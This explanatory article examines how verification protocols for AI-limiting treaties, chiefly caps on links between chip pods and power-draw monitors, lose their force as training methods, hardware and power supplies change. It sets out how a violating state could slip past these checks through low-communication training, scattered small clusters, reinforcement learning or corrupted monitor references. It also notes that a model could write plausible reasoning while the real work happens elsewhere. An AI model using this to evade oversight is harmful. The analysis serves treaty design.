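# How verification protocols for AI become obsolete when AI architectures change

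## What a verification protocol assumes about the AI system it checks

A verification protocol for artificial intelligence is an agreed procedure for checking another party's claim about an AI system. The claim may concern which model produced an answer, how a developer trained a model, or what the computers in a data centre are doing. Companies and domestic regulators could use such protocols, but much of the research concerns possible treaties between rival states to limit AI development. Neither state would keep to the limit for long if it had to take the other's word. Many of the proposed protocols rely on features of today's models, training methods and chips. Those features change quickly, and when they do, a protocol can become obsolete, meaning that it loses its usefulness even though nobody has attacked it or cheated.

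Verification moved closer to practical politics in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which does not involve checking claims (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that each could check.

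### Two states and a limit on training

Suppose two states agree not to train AI models above a certain size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a treaty, led by the United States and China. It measures training runs in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. The ban would cover training runs as large as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

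Inspectors would be looking for large groups of chips. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a training run on a thousand H100s would reach the banned size in about a month. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities, and a run on 16 would need about five years.

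The prover is the party that makes a claim, and the verifier is the party that checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that in a treaty between equals each state is both, because it proves claims about its own data centres and verifies claims about the other side's.

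In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the verifier must confirm that the prover's declared uses of computing power are real and permitted, and that there are no undeclared uses. Ruling out undeclared uses is demanding. A data centre with a thousand H100s could finish about twelve forbidden runs in a year, so the operator has to account for more than nine-tenths of the chips' time before a verifier can rule out even one forbidden run.

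Verifiers watch the computers rather than the models mostly because nobody can yet check the models well. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged current techniques for understanding the inner workings of models inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that inspectors can count, and a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced ones. The verifier therefore looks at the computers and infers what the models on them are doing, which requires assumptions about how AI works.

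### What the machines are computing

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed architecture for combining them with an input. The architecture defines which operations the model performs and how they connect. The input is text, which software first cuts into short pieces called tokens.

The dominant architecture is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. For each token, a transformer computes how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. It then transforms the result for each token separately, and repeats both steps through dozens of layers. Nearly all of this computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which manufacturers design AI chips to do.

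Many recent transformers are also mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many sub-networks and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model can hold far more weights than it uses on any one token, so its size is a poor guide to how much computing each token takes. The traffic between chips also varies with the text.

Training sets the model's weights. The model processes some data, then the training software calculates how each weight should change to improve the result (together, these corrections are the gradient) and applies the changes. This cycle repeats many times. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts,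 and the training software adjusts the weights to raise the scores.

Inference is running a finished model to produce output. It uses the same kinds of chips as training and much of the same arithmetic, which is the main reason a verifier has trouble telling the two apart. *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) plain-language guide to a longer report by two of its researchers, describes a hypothetical state that claims to use its chips only for inference, and other states need a way to test that claim. Reinforcement learning makes the test harder, because a model that produces millions of attempts for scoring is doing inference as part of its training.

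### Operations, training methods and hardware

A protocol can depend on which operations a model uses. One proposal would allow AI chips to run only operations, or whole programs, on a list that an international authority has approved. If developers adopt an architecture with a new kind of layer, the authority must examine the layer and extend the list before anyone can lawfully run the architecture.

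Checks on a model's written reasoning also depend on its architecture. Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, and a monitor can read those steps for signs of forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists monitoring inference content among 28 candidate ways to police a ban on AI research. If a model instead kept its intermediate steps as lists of numbers, the monitor would have no written reasoning to read.

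A protocol can also depend on the training method, which can change while the architecture stays the same. Large training runs now split the data across many groups of chips, which must exchange gradients. Caps on the data links between groups rely on this exchange, so they would be less effective against a training method that rarely exchanged gradients.

A verification protocol makes assumptions about hardware as soon as a treaty has to define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the longer report behind MIRI's guide, borrow the definition in US export controls, which depends on total performance, performance for a given chip area, and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. They note that the US government had already had to revise those criteria once. Baker and colleagues declined to define large-scale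 computing by today's leading chips, because one year's industrial equipment may be consumer equipment in a later year. They refer instead to thousands of "high-end" chips and let the meaning of "high-end" change with the market. That keeps the definition current, but two rival states would then have to agree, every year or so, on what it covers.

Current experiments are also tied to particular machines. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200s and a second company's test site with H100 servers. Amodo builds verification hardware and has an interest in the field's growth. A pilot's results will not carry over to the next generation of chips without more work.

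### Obsolete, broken and disobeyed

Verification between the two states can also fail for reasons unrelated to technical change. One state may violate the agreement by keeping a secret data centre. Or its engineers may extract the private key that a chip uses to sign reports of its location, and use it to make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem for location reports, and a protocol that falls to such an attack is broken rather than obsolete. A protocol can become obsolete even when both states obey the rules and the keys are safe. One way to identify obsolescence is to assume that every party is honest and ask whether the verifier can still conclude from a passing result what it could before.

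The distinction blurs in practice, because a state that wants to cheat will adopt any new method that makes cheating cheap. Scher and Thiergart think a good regime should raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. They argue that a state intent on violating a treaty could easily afford to split a run among twenty data centres if doing so added 30 percent to the cost. They also warn against confusing what AI companies do to save some money with what a government could do if it had to. Much of what looks like a fixed property of AI is a practice companies follow because it saves money, and a fall in the price of the alternative is enough to defeat a protocol that relies on it.

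### Loud and silent failure

It matters a great deal whether anyone notices when a protocol fails. A loud failure is an obvious one, such as when the protocol rejects honest work or will not run at all. The list of approved operations fails loudly. The first model with an unlisted kind of layer will not start, so its owner complains the same day and the two states can negotiate an addition.

A protocol fails silently when it keeps producing reports of compliance that no longer mean anything. Suppose that gaming graphics cards, which the treaty's definition of an AI chip excludes, become good enough that thousands of them together can train a large model. Inspectors would still find every listed chip in place and report compliance. Their count would be accurate, but it would no longer show whether anyone was training a large model. Scher and Thiergart, who raise this possibility, expect that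 whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably detect a large pool of gaming cards, in which case the discovery would come from outside the protocol.

The same check on a model's written reasoning can fail loudly or silently. If models stop writing out their reasoning, the monitor has nothing to read and the failure is obvious. If they keep writing plausible steps while the work that matters happens elsewhere in the network, the monitor detects no problem. The type of failure seems to depend on how a protocol treats the unfamiliar. A protocol will tend to fail loudly if it lets through only what it recognises, and silently if it passes everything except known signs of a violation.

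Silent failure is worse than loud failure because nobody repairs a protocol that appears to work. A state that keeps honouring the agreement does so on false assurance, and might have chosen differently had it known. One side is also likely to know before the other, since whoever invents the new method learns first that the old check has stopped working. Loud failures also do harm, because they hold up legitimate work. A verifier who faces a stream of false alarms will be tempted to loosen the settings until the alarms stop, which may turn the loud failure into a silent one.

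The speed of technical progress affects how much warning there is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little more than four years a run of 10^22 FLOP, which their draft leaves unmonitored, would produce what a run of 10^24 FLOP produces now, even though every measurement would still be correct. Baker and colleagues treat choosing a meaningful limit as a separate problem from verifying that people respect it. That is a fair division of labour, but a state that relies on the treaty suffers whether the limit or the verification fails. States could at least foresee a steady decline. Scher and colleagues worry more about jumps. The same research estimates that the transformer alone cut the necessary computing about sevenfold, or roughly two years' progress in one step. They say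 another innovation of that size could threaten the agreement and its verification with little warning.

### Which mechanisms should outlast present models

Scher and Thiergart sorted methods of checking for forbidden training runs by how well each would work after a change of paradigm. They use "current paradigm" to mean transformer-based language models and pre-training.

| Mechanism | What the verifier relies on | Expected fate under a new paradigm |
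|---|---|---|
| Inference-only chips | The chips run finished models well and train very badly | Highly specific to present models |
| Classifying work from external measurements, including caps on links between chips | Training and inference differ in power draw or data traffic | Highly specific to present models |
| Some classifiers inside security hardware | A secure processor can recognise the kind of work a chip is doing | Highly specific to present models |
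| Partial re-execution | Repeating parts of a recorded computation gives matching results | Survives with changes of detail |
| Updatable security hardware in general | An authority can rewrite the checks that the hardware performs | Survives with changes of detail |
| Inspectors with access to code | A person can read what the chips are running | Survives with changes of detail |

In the upper half of the table, the verifier judges a computation by a side effect or limitation that happens to accompany present methods. In the lower half, the verifier either examines the computation itself or can replace the test. Inference-only chips illustrate the difference. MIRI notes that a market for inference-specialised chips has grown since late 2024, and some of these chips may train badly because they can perform operations only in an inflexible order. This inflexibility would reassure a verifier,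 but it also ties the chip to the models its designers had in mind.

Two informed people made this prediction in November 2024 without running an experiment to support it. Pre-training still dominated the discussion of computing limits then, though they did say that international rules might later have to cover other stages of training, and inference. The durable mechanisms also make assumptions. Re-execution works only if someone has recorded the computation and can repeat it. Updatable hardware helps only if the chip lets it observe whatever the new test requires, and an inspector has to understand the code. The prediction can be checked against the record of bandwidth caps, power monitoring, re-execution and security chips.

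The more durable mechanisms take longer to develop or require states to disclose more. Scher and Thiergart thought that states could introduce caps on chip links in under a year, without showing anyone their code. They estimated that partial re-execution would take one to five years to develop, and updatable security hardware two to five. Inspectors could start at once, but they would read material that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. States that are in a hurry or badly distrust each other would therefore tend to favour the mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart expect to age worst.

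All six mechanisms also assume that advanced AI will keep needing large numbers of specialised chips. Harack and colleagues are fairly confident that control of hardware will stay relevant however AI paradigms evolve, because every AI system has to run on some computer and specialised chips greatly outperform the rest. Scher and colleagues are less sure. They concede that their draft may rely too heavily on the present paradigm, and they think that approaches other than deep learning, the family of methods that includes the transformer, would probably need far less computing. Both groups could be right, since hardware may remain necessary but become too cheap and common to monitor. Harack and colleagues do allow for rapid gains in efficiency and for training spread over many small data centres, but verification at that scale takes much more work than counting chips in a few large buildings.

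Scher and colleagues propose slowing the change itself. Their draft treaty prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and Scher gives decentralised training methods as an example of research that would undermine verification. Such a ban would be hard to police. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, to develop. Proving that an idea works at full scale takes many more chips and is easier to detect. But a cluster of eight is half the size that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, so inspectors of declared data centres would not see it.

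## Limits on the links between chips

Limits on the links between chips are among the checks that states could introduce soonest. Scher and Thiergart consider them especially promising, but warn that the limits may have to change over time and could lose their effect if training methods shifted substantially. An operator would divide its chips into groups called pods, each of 128 H100s in their example. Inside a pod, the chips would keep their usual fast connections, which often exceed 400 gigabits per second. Each pod's connection to the outside would carry only about 1 megabit per second, which is slow even for a home internet line. A pod is big enough to run a large language model by itself, and the questions and answers fit through the slow connection. It could not usefully join a large training run, because the pods in such a run have to exchange gradients, which are far too large for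 that connection.

The arrangement suits rival states because inspectors can check it without reading any code. They do need to enter the building, where they examine the cables and a physical switch and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart would also consider enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, since a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could connect a pod to a training run. The switch needs a fast setting because a model with 405 billion weights would take about 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

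*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to limit the links between chips. One is to connect a fixed set of chips in a permanent pod. The other is to set an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them, based on what the operator is permitted to do. The adjustable cap should remain useful for longer, if someone knows when to adjust it. The 2022 US rule on chip exports already used link speed as a criterion.

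### How much room there is for a cap

A cap on how fast a pod can exchange data must be above the rate the pod needs to serve users and below the rate it needs to take part in training. The round numbers that follow are illustrative.

In conventional training of a model with 100 billion weights, each pod works on its own share of the data and, after every step, sends a gradient containing one number per weight. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the gradient is 200 gigabytes (GB). If a step takes ten seconds, the pod must send 20 GB a second. If the same pod instead serves users, producing 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it sends 0.4 megabytes (MB) a second. Training therefore needs 50,000 times as much bandwidth as serving users, so a cap can be set well above what serving needs and well below what training needs.

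The gap shrinks if the pods exchange updates less often. With one exchange every 500 steps, training needs 40 MB/s, which is 100 times the rate for serving users. If the pods also send 4 bits per number instead of 16, training needs 10 MB/s, or 25 times the serving rate.

This ratio is also the most that a cap can slow a secret training run without slowing honest users. Scher and Thiergart wanted a cap to make large training runs about 100 times slower, but a 25-fold gap is too small for that.

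Their own calculation starts from a much wider gap. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, they found that a pod would need 131 GB/s for training and 85 kilobytes a second (KB/s) for text, a ratio of about 1.5 million. To allow for better training methods, they assumed exchanges a hundred times less frequent and a hundred times smaller. That reduced the training requirement to 13.1 MB/s, still about 150 times the rate for text. They suggested a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s).

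Much of the difference between the two calculations comes from model size. A larger model has more weights to exchange, and a pod running it produces fewer tokens a second. A cap therefore becomes weaker as developers learn to get the same ability from smaller models. Mixture-of-experts models help the verifier, because pods must exchange updates for all the weights, including the many that any one token doesn't use.

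### Training with fewer exchanges

The 500-step interval comes from DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how it works. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with an identical copy of the model.
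2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, and exchanges nothing with the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with, and the sites average these differences. With M sites, starting weights θ, and weights θₘ at site m after training, the average is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ).
4. The training software treats Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient and uses it to update the shared model. Every site copies the result, and the next round begins.

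The update in the last step uses momentum, meaning it continues partly in the direction of earlier updates. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) recounts that DiLoCo's inventors found this gives a much better model than averaging the copies.

With 500 steps in a round, the total traffic falls 500-fold. The original method still needed a fast link for a short time, because it sent everything at once at the end of the round, and a cap applies at every moment. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, avoids this burst by dividing the weights into fragments and sending them at different times while training continues. The figures of 40 and 10 MB/s in the worked example assume that traffic is spread out in this way.

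Streaming DiLoCo also sends only 4 bits per number. It is unsettled whether training can work with fewer. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre and found that a tiny model of 22,000 weights needed about 5 bits when trained to completion. For a language model of 70 million weights, 1 bit was enough, but only in the early part of training, when rough updates do less damage.

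The first DiLoCo models were also small. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a model of 150 million weights across eight sites with 500 times less communication, and it predicted text better than a conventionally trained baseline. Scher and Thiergart note that when the same team trained a model of 1.1 billion weights, the method did slightly worse than conventional training if the sites communicated every 125 steps, and worse still if they communicated every 500.

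### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Much larger models followed. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of 107 billion weights on a deliberately slowed network. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model over the public internet and let anyone with enough chips join. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reported a run spread across four regions of the United States. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) pooled hundreds of machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards.

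| Run | Weights | Links between sites | Result against conventional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 107 billion | 1 Gb/s, emulated | Loss (prediction error) of 4.20 against 3.90 after 4,000 steps |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | At most 500 Mb/s in and 110 Mb/s out | Better than Llama 2 70B on some benchmarks, worse on others |
| Douillard | 12 billion | 2 to 5 Gb/s | Average benchmark score of 64.1% against 64.4% in tests with Gemma 4 models |
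| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | Ordinary internet, hundreds of Mb/s | Similar loss, at 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster |

The run with the most weights is the weakest evidence. Qi and colleagues stopped it after 4,000 steps, and all 160 of their chips were on a network that they had slowed with software. The difference in loss was 0.3, which means that the model gives each correct next token roughly a quarter less probability. They call this difference negligible, but a developer would notice it. However, their method processed 357 times as many tokens a second as conventional training over the same slow links, and a state that could not train the model any other way might accept the lower quality.

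Qi and colleagues also tried 500 steps between exchanges on a model with 1.3 billion weights, and got a loss of 5.37, compared with 4.06 for conventional training. This was not a very fair test of the method, because the run was so short that it had time for only eight exchanges. Still, the larger runs all used shorter intervals, and 500 steps is probably optimistic for a big model at present. With 100 steps and 4 bits, the gap in the worked example is 125-fold, just enough to meet Scher and Thiergart's target.

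Lidin and colleagues provide the best evidence that the method works in practice, because they completed their training run. They trained their model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is half the amount at which the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained centrally on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scoring 80.6 percent against 84.3. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether scattered sites could produce a leading model today.

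Each round of that run consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of exchange, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. The exchange was short because each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 and carried the rest over to later rounds. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, which averages about 0.22 bits per weight. In the worked example, sending this amount every 30 steps, as Lidin and colleagues did, would take about 9 MB/s, roughly the same as sending 4 bits per weight every 500 steps. Sending 0.22 bits per weight every 500 steps would take only about 0.5 MB/s, and the gap would almost disappear. None of the four groups combined such long intervals with such heavy compression, and each method reduces quality somewhat on its own.

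The DeepMind results suggest that the loss of quality need not grow with model size. Douillard, Rush and colleagues matched the quality of conventional training at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, and did about as well with mixtures of experts. In simulated runs across eight data centres, their method needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for conventional training.

All four groups had links at least a hundred times as fast as the 1 Mb/s cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed. The groups' current methods would defeat a cap set at the speed of good home broadband, but not the 1 Mb/s cap.

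### Video, and attempts for reinforcement learning

The gap also narrows because some honest uses need much more bandwidth than text does. A stream of compressed high-definition video takes roughly 5 Mb/s. A pod that generated sixteen such streams would send 10 MB/s, as much as low-communication training needs in the worked example, so no single cap could allow the video and prevent the training. Scher and Thiergart anticipated this problem but were unsure how to solve it. They suggest that most pods could handle only text, with extra oversight for the rest, or that models could accept pictures and video but not produce them. Either would seriously restrict a lawful business.

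Reinforcement learning creates a different problem. A pod that generates attempts for scoring sends out text, as it would when serving customers, so its traffic stays well under the cap. The pod also needs new weights from time to time. In the worked example, these would take almost six days to arrive at 0.4 MB/s, but the operator could load them whenever the switch is on its fast setting. Only the cluster that updates the weights needs fast links throughout, and it can be much smaller than the run as a whole if most of the computing goes into generating attempts. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar case, in which the main use of computing in training becomes inference to produce synthetic training data. A cap would do little to slow such a run.

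The fast setting could help ordinary training too. Pods that trained separately for 48 hours, at ten seconds a step, would complete about 17,000 steps between exchanges. That is far more than any of these groups attempted, but the verifier also has to keep comparing this interval with the state of the art.

### What defenders of the cap can reply

The verifier can tighten the cap much further for text. Scher and Thiergart think software could compress text to less than one bit per token. At one bit, the pod in the worked example would need only 12.5 KB/s to serve its users, while low-communication training at 10 MB/s would need 800 times as much. This is a strong argument for their view that better training methods are unlikely to close the gap entirely. However, a tighter cap doesn't address reinforcement learning, and it makes video harder to accommodate.

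A tight cap also has to stop pods from sharing a model in other ways. A violator could spread the layers of one model over many pods, which would then pass along intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each result is a list of 5,000 numbers, and a 1 Mb/s link carries 12.5 such lists a second. Even with hundredfold compression, they calculated that training would run about 2,000 times slower than Meta's did. Avraham and colleagues have since achieved about that much compression in a real run. Their result leaves Scher and Thiergart's conclusion intact, but the estimate no longer includes a generous allowance for future progress.

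Another reply is that low-communication training wastes computing power, so violators lose something even when they succeed. The published losses are small. At 63 percent efficiency, a violator needs about 1.6 times as many chips for the same work, and Lidin and colleagues lost only about 5 percent of their computing time to communication. Neither loss would matter much to a determined government. The loss would be much larger under a cap of 1 Mb/s, so this reply depends on keeping the cap tight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a judgement by Ramiah and colleagues that the usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth. This is a good argument against a loose cap, but it is weaker against one set low enough to allow for a 10,000-fold improvement.

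A more serious problem is that a cap binds only the data centres that inspectors visit. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixty-three clusters of that size, linked by ordinary internet connections with no cap, would have about a thousand chips and at 63 percent efficiency could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about a month and a half. The participants in Lidin and colleagues' run were not much bigger than these clusters. Each had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together do the work of perhaps 18 H100s, and no more than twenty participants contributed to any one round.

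*The Closing Window* (2026) lists several responses. Regulators could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. In DiLoCo every site holds a full copy of the model, so a site with too little memory could not take part. But in Avraham and colleagues' run each machine held only a slice of the model, and a memory limit would have to be very low to prevent such a run. Regulators could also monitor smaller clusters, which means tracking more owners and intruding on more of them. Internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, although a competent violator might disguise them, and 10 MB/s is no more than a few households use to stream television. The remaining option is to rely on intelligence agencies.

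These responses all try to find scattered chips, which Baker and colleagues treat as a necessary part of any verification scheme. For known data centres, they propose devices that read the traffic between chips and compare it with the work that the operator declared. This approach does not depend on training needing more bandwidth than inference, but the operator must let the devices examine data that a simple cap leaves private. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only its declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a much more sceptical argument by Mueller that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing. That overstates the case while leading models still need tens of thousands of specialised chips, but each training run on scattered chips makes the argument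 a little more plausible.

### Whether anyone would notice

If honest use outgrows the cap, for example because customers want video or a new model no longer runs well on 128 chips, the operator complains. But if training shrinks to fit under the cap, the checks do not detect it. The cameras confirm that every switch stays on its slow setting, and the inspectors truthfully report that no pod has exceeded 1 Mb/s, while a large training run goes on.

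The loud failure can also lead to the silent one. Suppose the two states respond to complaints about video by raising the cap to 80 Mb/s (10 MB/s). That is enough for the low-communication training in the worked example, but both governments would probably regard the change as a technical adjustment.

For now, verifiers would get some warning, because the groups that develop these methods publish them, usually with the bandwidth they used. Officials could redo the calculation every few months and tighten the cap when necessary. The research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty might well slow the development of these methods, but it would probably also end this warning. If one state continued the research in secret, only that state would know when the cap had stopped working.

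## Recognising a workload from its electric current

A bandwidth cap restricts what chips can do, while a power sensor measures their electricity use so that the verifier can try to tell whether they are doing the work the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart expected both methods to become less useful over time. Power sensing is still attractive because the verifier owns the sensor and the operator's software cannot alter its readings. The readings are also too coarse to reveal much about the model, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that this can be an advantage when states worry about leaking commercial secrets.

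### Why training and inference look different

A chip draws more current when more of its circuits are switching. It draws a lot while multiplying large tables of numbers, and less while waiting for data from memory or from another chip. A coil around the supply cable picks up these changes through the cable's magnetic field.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update. The forward pass is the same computation as inference. The backward pass calculates the gradient and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimiser update changes the weights. It mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the current dips.

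Inference has its own pattern. In the first stage, called prefill, the chip can process all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and spends much of the stage fetching weights from memory.

Training on many chips adds a regular cycle to the power draw, because the chips compute, pause to exchange gradients, and compute again, nearly in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a cycle of about one second in which power falls by roughly 30 percent during the exchange. Inference lacks this cycle because users' requests start and finish at irregular times. In the simulations, measuring a whole data centre's power twice a second was enough to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of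 1 percent.

Most of these differences come from the way today's software schedules work on today's chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that the energy used by the backward pass is more fundamental, because a developer cannot train a model without that pass. But a verifier outside the chip does not know how much energy each operation used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied Nvidia's A100 chip and calculated how much hidden work a verifier could not rule out from power readings, even after checking the declared number format. In the worst case, this was 116 percent of the work the chip could do in that format over the whole period. In a test, they hid 41 percent. Total energy is therefore weak evidence, and most proposals rely on the pattern of the current over time.

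### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

The obvious way to use the pattern is to fit a classifier to examples of training and inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a statistical model only to work that the operator had declared, and treated anything unlike it as suspect. Scher and Thiergart had proposed a check of this kind in 2024, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tried it with sensors outside the chip.

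The experiment used one Nvidia H200 NVL chip and one transformer with 168 million weights. A Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a cable, recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 measures of each, covering the frequencies in the signal and how it rose and fell. None of the measures depended on the absolute size of the current.

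The recordings of declared work, called the reference, had two parts from different days. Kimpson fitted the model to one part so that it could score how unusual any new window was. He used the other part to set the threshold at the score that only 5 percent of its windows exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five successive windows were over the threshold.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, training alternated with declared inference in 188 episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

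That false-alarm rate mostly reflects idle time, because the chip was running decode for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Decode produced no alarms, but half an hour is too short to rule out a true rate of up to six an hour. The test day included no prefill. The margin was also thin, as a few windows of honest decode looked more unusual than the best-disguised training did.

Kimpson lists other limits. Llama 3.1 405B is about 2,400 times larger than the model in the experiment, and frontier training uses many chips, so a single probe might have to measure their combined current. An operator that serves many models would declare far more than three kinds of work, and nobody has tested how the reference grows as more kinds are declared. The disguises in the experiment did not adapt to the detector, whereas a determined state's would.

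It is also uncertain how stable a reference is over time. With the full reference, the monitor flagged only 5 of 850 windows of decode from four days, all five at the very start of a run. When Kimpson built a much shorter reference from about four minutes of a single day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the decode from other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the run the reference came from. The model and the chip were the same throughout. A reference may therefore need recordings from several days just to cover ordinary variation, and how it would hold up over months is unknown.

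### How a reference fails

Kimpson also tested the monitor with a deliberately incomplete reference that contained only decode. The alarm then sounded for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle as declared, and 164 of the 188 training episodes began while an alarm was already sounding. An operator that honestly switched to an unfamiliar kind of model would probably cause the same failure. The verifier would know that something was wrong but could not use the monitor until the problem was fixed.

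A corrupted reference can go unnoticed. If the operator runs training while the verifier is recording, the monitor can come to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. That is an attack rather than obsolescence, but Kimpson got the same result from a reference that contained no training. The model was fitted only to decode, while the recordings used to set the threshold also included idling. Idling scored as so abnormal that the threshold ended up above the scores for training, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes without a single false alarm.

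An official who wanted to stop the alarms from a new model could easily make the mistake of adding recordings of that model to the part of the reference that sets the threshold, but not refitting the statistical model. The monitor might then also stop detecting training.

Kimpson proposes running some known training to see whether the monitor detects it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the blind one flagged 0.17 percent. The test training should closely resemble the declared work, because a monitor can still detect undisguised training after it has stopped detecting disguised training.

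### When the operator changes something

If the operator adopts an architecture with a new kind of layer, the layer will probably need a different balance of arithmetic and memory traffic, so its current will match none of the recordings. The verifier then has to record the new model's current during prefill and decode, preferably over several days, and include the model in both parts of the reference.

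A new number format can have the same effect. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that an operation on 8-bit integers could take as little as 0.53 trillionths of a joule, compared with 0.77 for 16-bit numbers. Kimpson's monitor doesn't use the size of the current, but changing the format also changes how long each stage takes, which probably changes the pattern.

The energy measurements agreed to within 2 to 3 percent across A100s of the same model, which suggests that identical chips might share a reference. New chips are harder to assess because the researchers expect larger differences between chip generations, firmware versions and cooling systems, but did not measure them.

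The power supply can change too, for reasons unrelated to AI models or cheating. Power swings during training strain the electricity grid, and *EasyRider* (2026) describes them as a major obstacle to building new data centres. It proposes a power supply that smooths out these swings within each rack of computers. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, built a 10-kilowatt prototype of a similar device with $3,500 of parts. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software solution, in which chips perform dummy calculations during pauses for communication.

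As this equipment spreads, a meter that detects training by its rhythm could miss it without raising an alarm, because a smooth supply looks like the absence of training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter between the energy store and the chips. That would not help against dummy calculations, which change what the chips themselves draw, although the simulated detector still found training when such calculations partly filled the pauses. Kimpson's monitor would be more likely to raise an alarm when it fails, since it flags anything unfamiliar.

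A shift towards reinforcement learning would probably defeat both methods without anyone noticing, much as it would defeat a bandwidth cap. During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task. This is inference, so the current should match the reference for inference, and recording that reference again would not help. Kimpson's recordings included no reinforcement learning, so they do not test this prediction.

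### Recording the reference again
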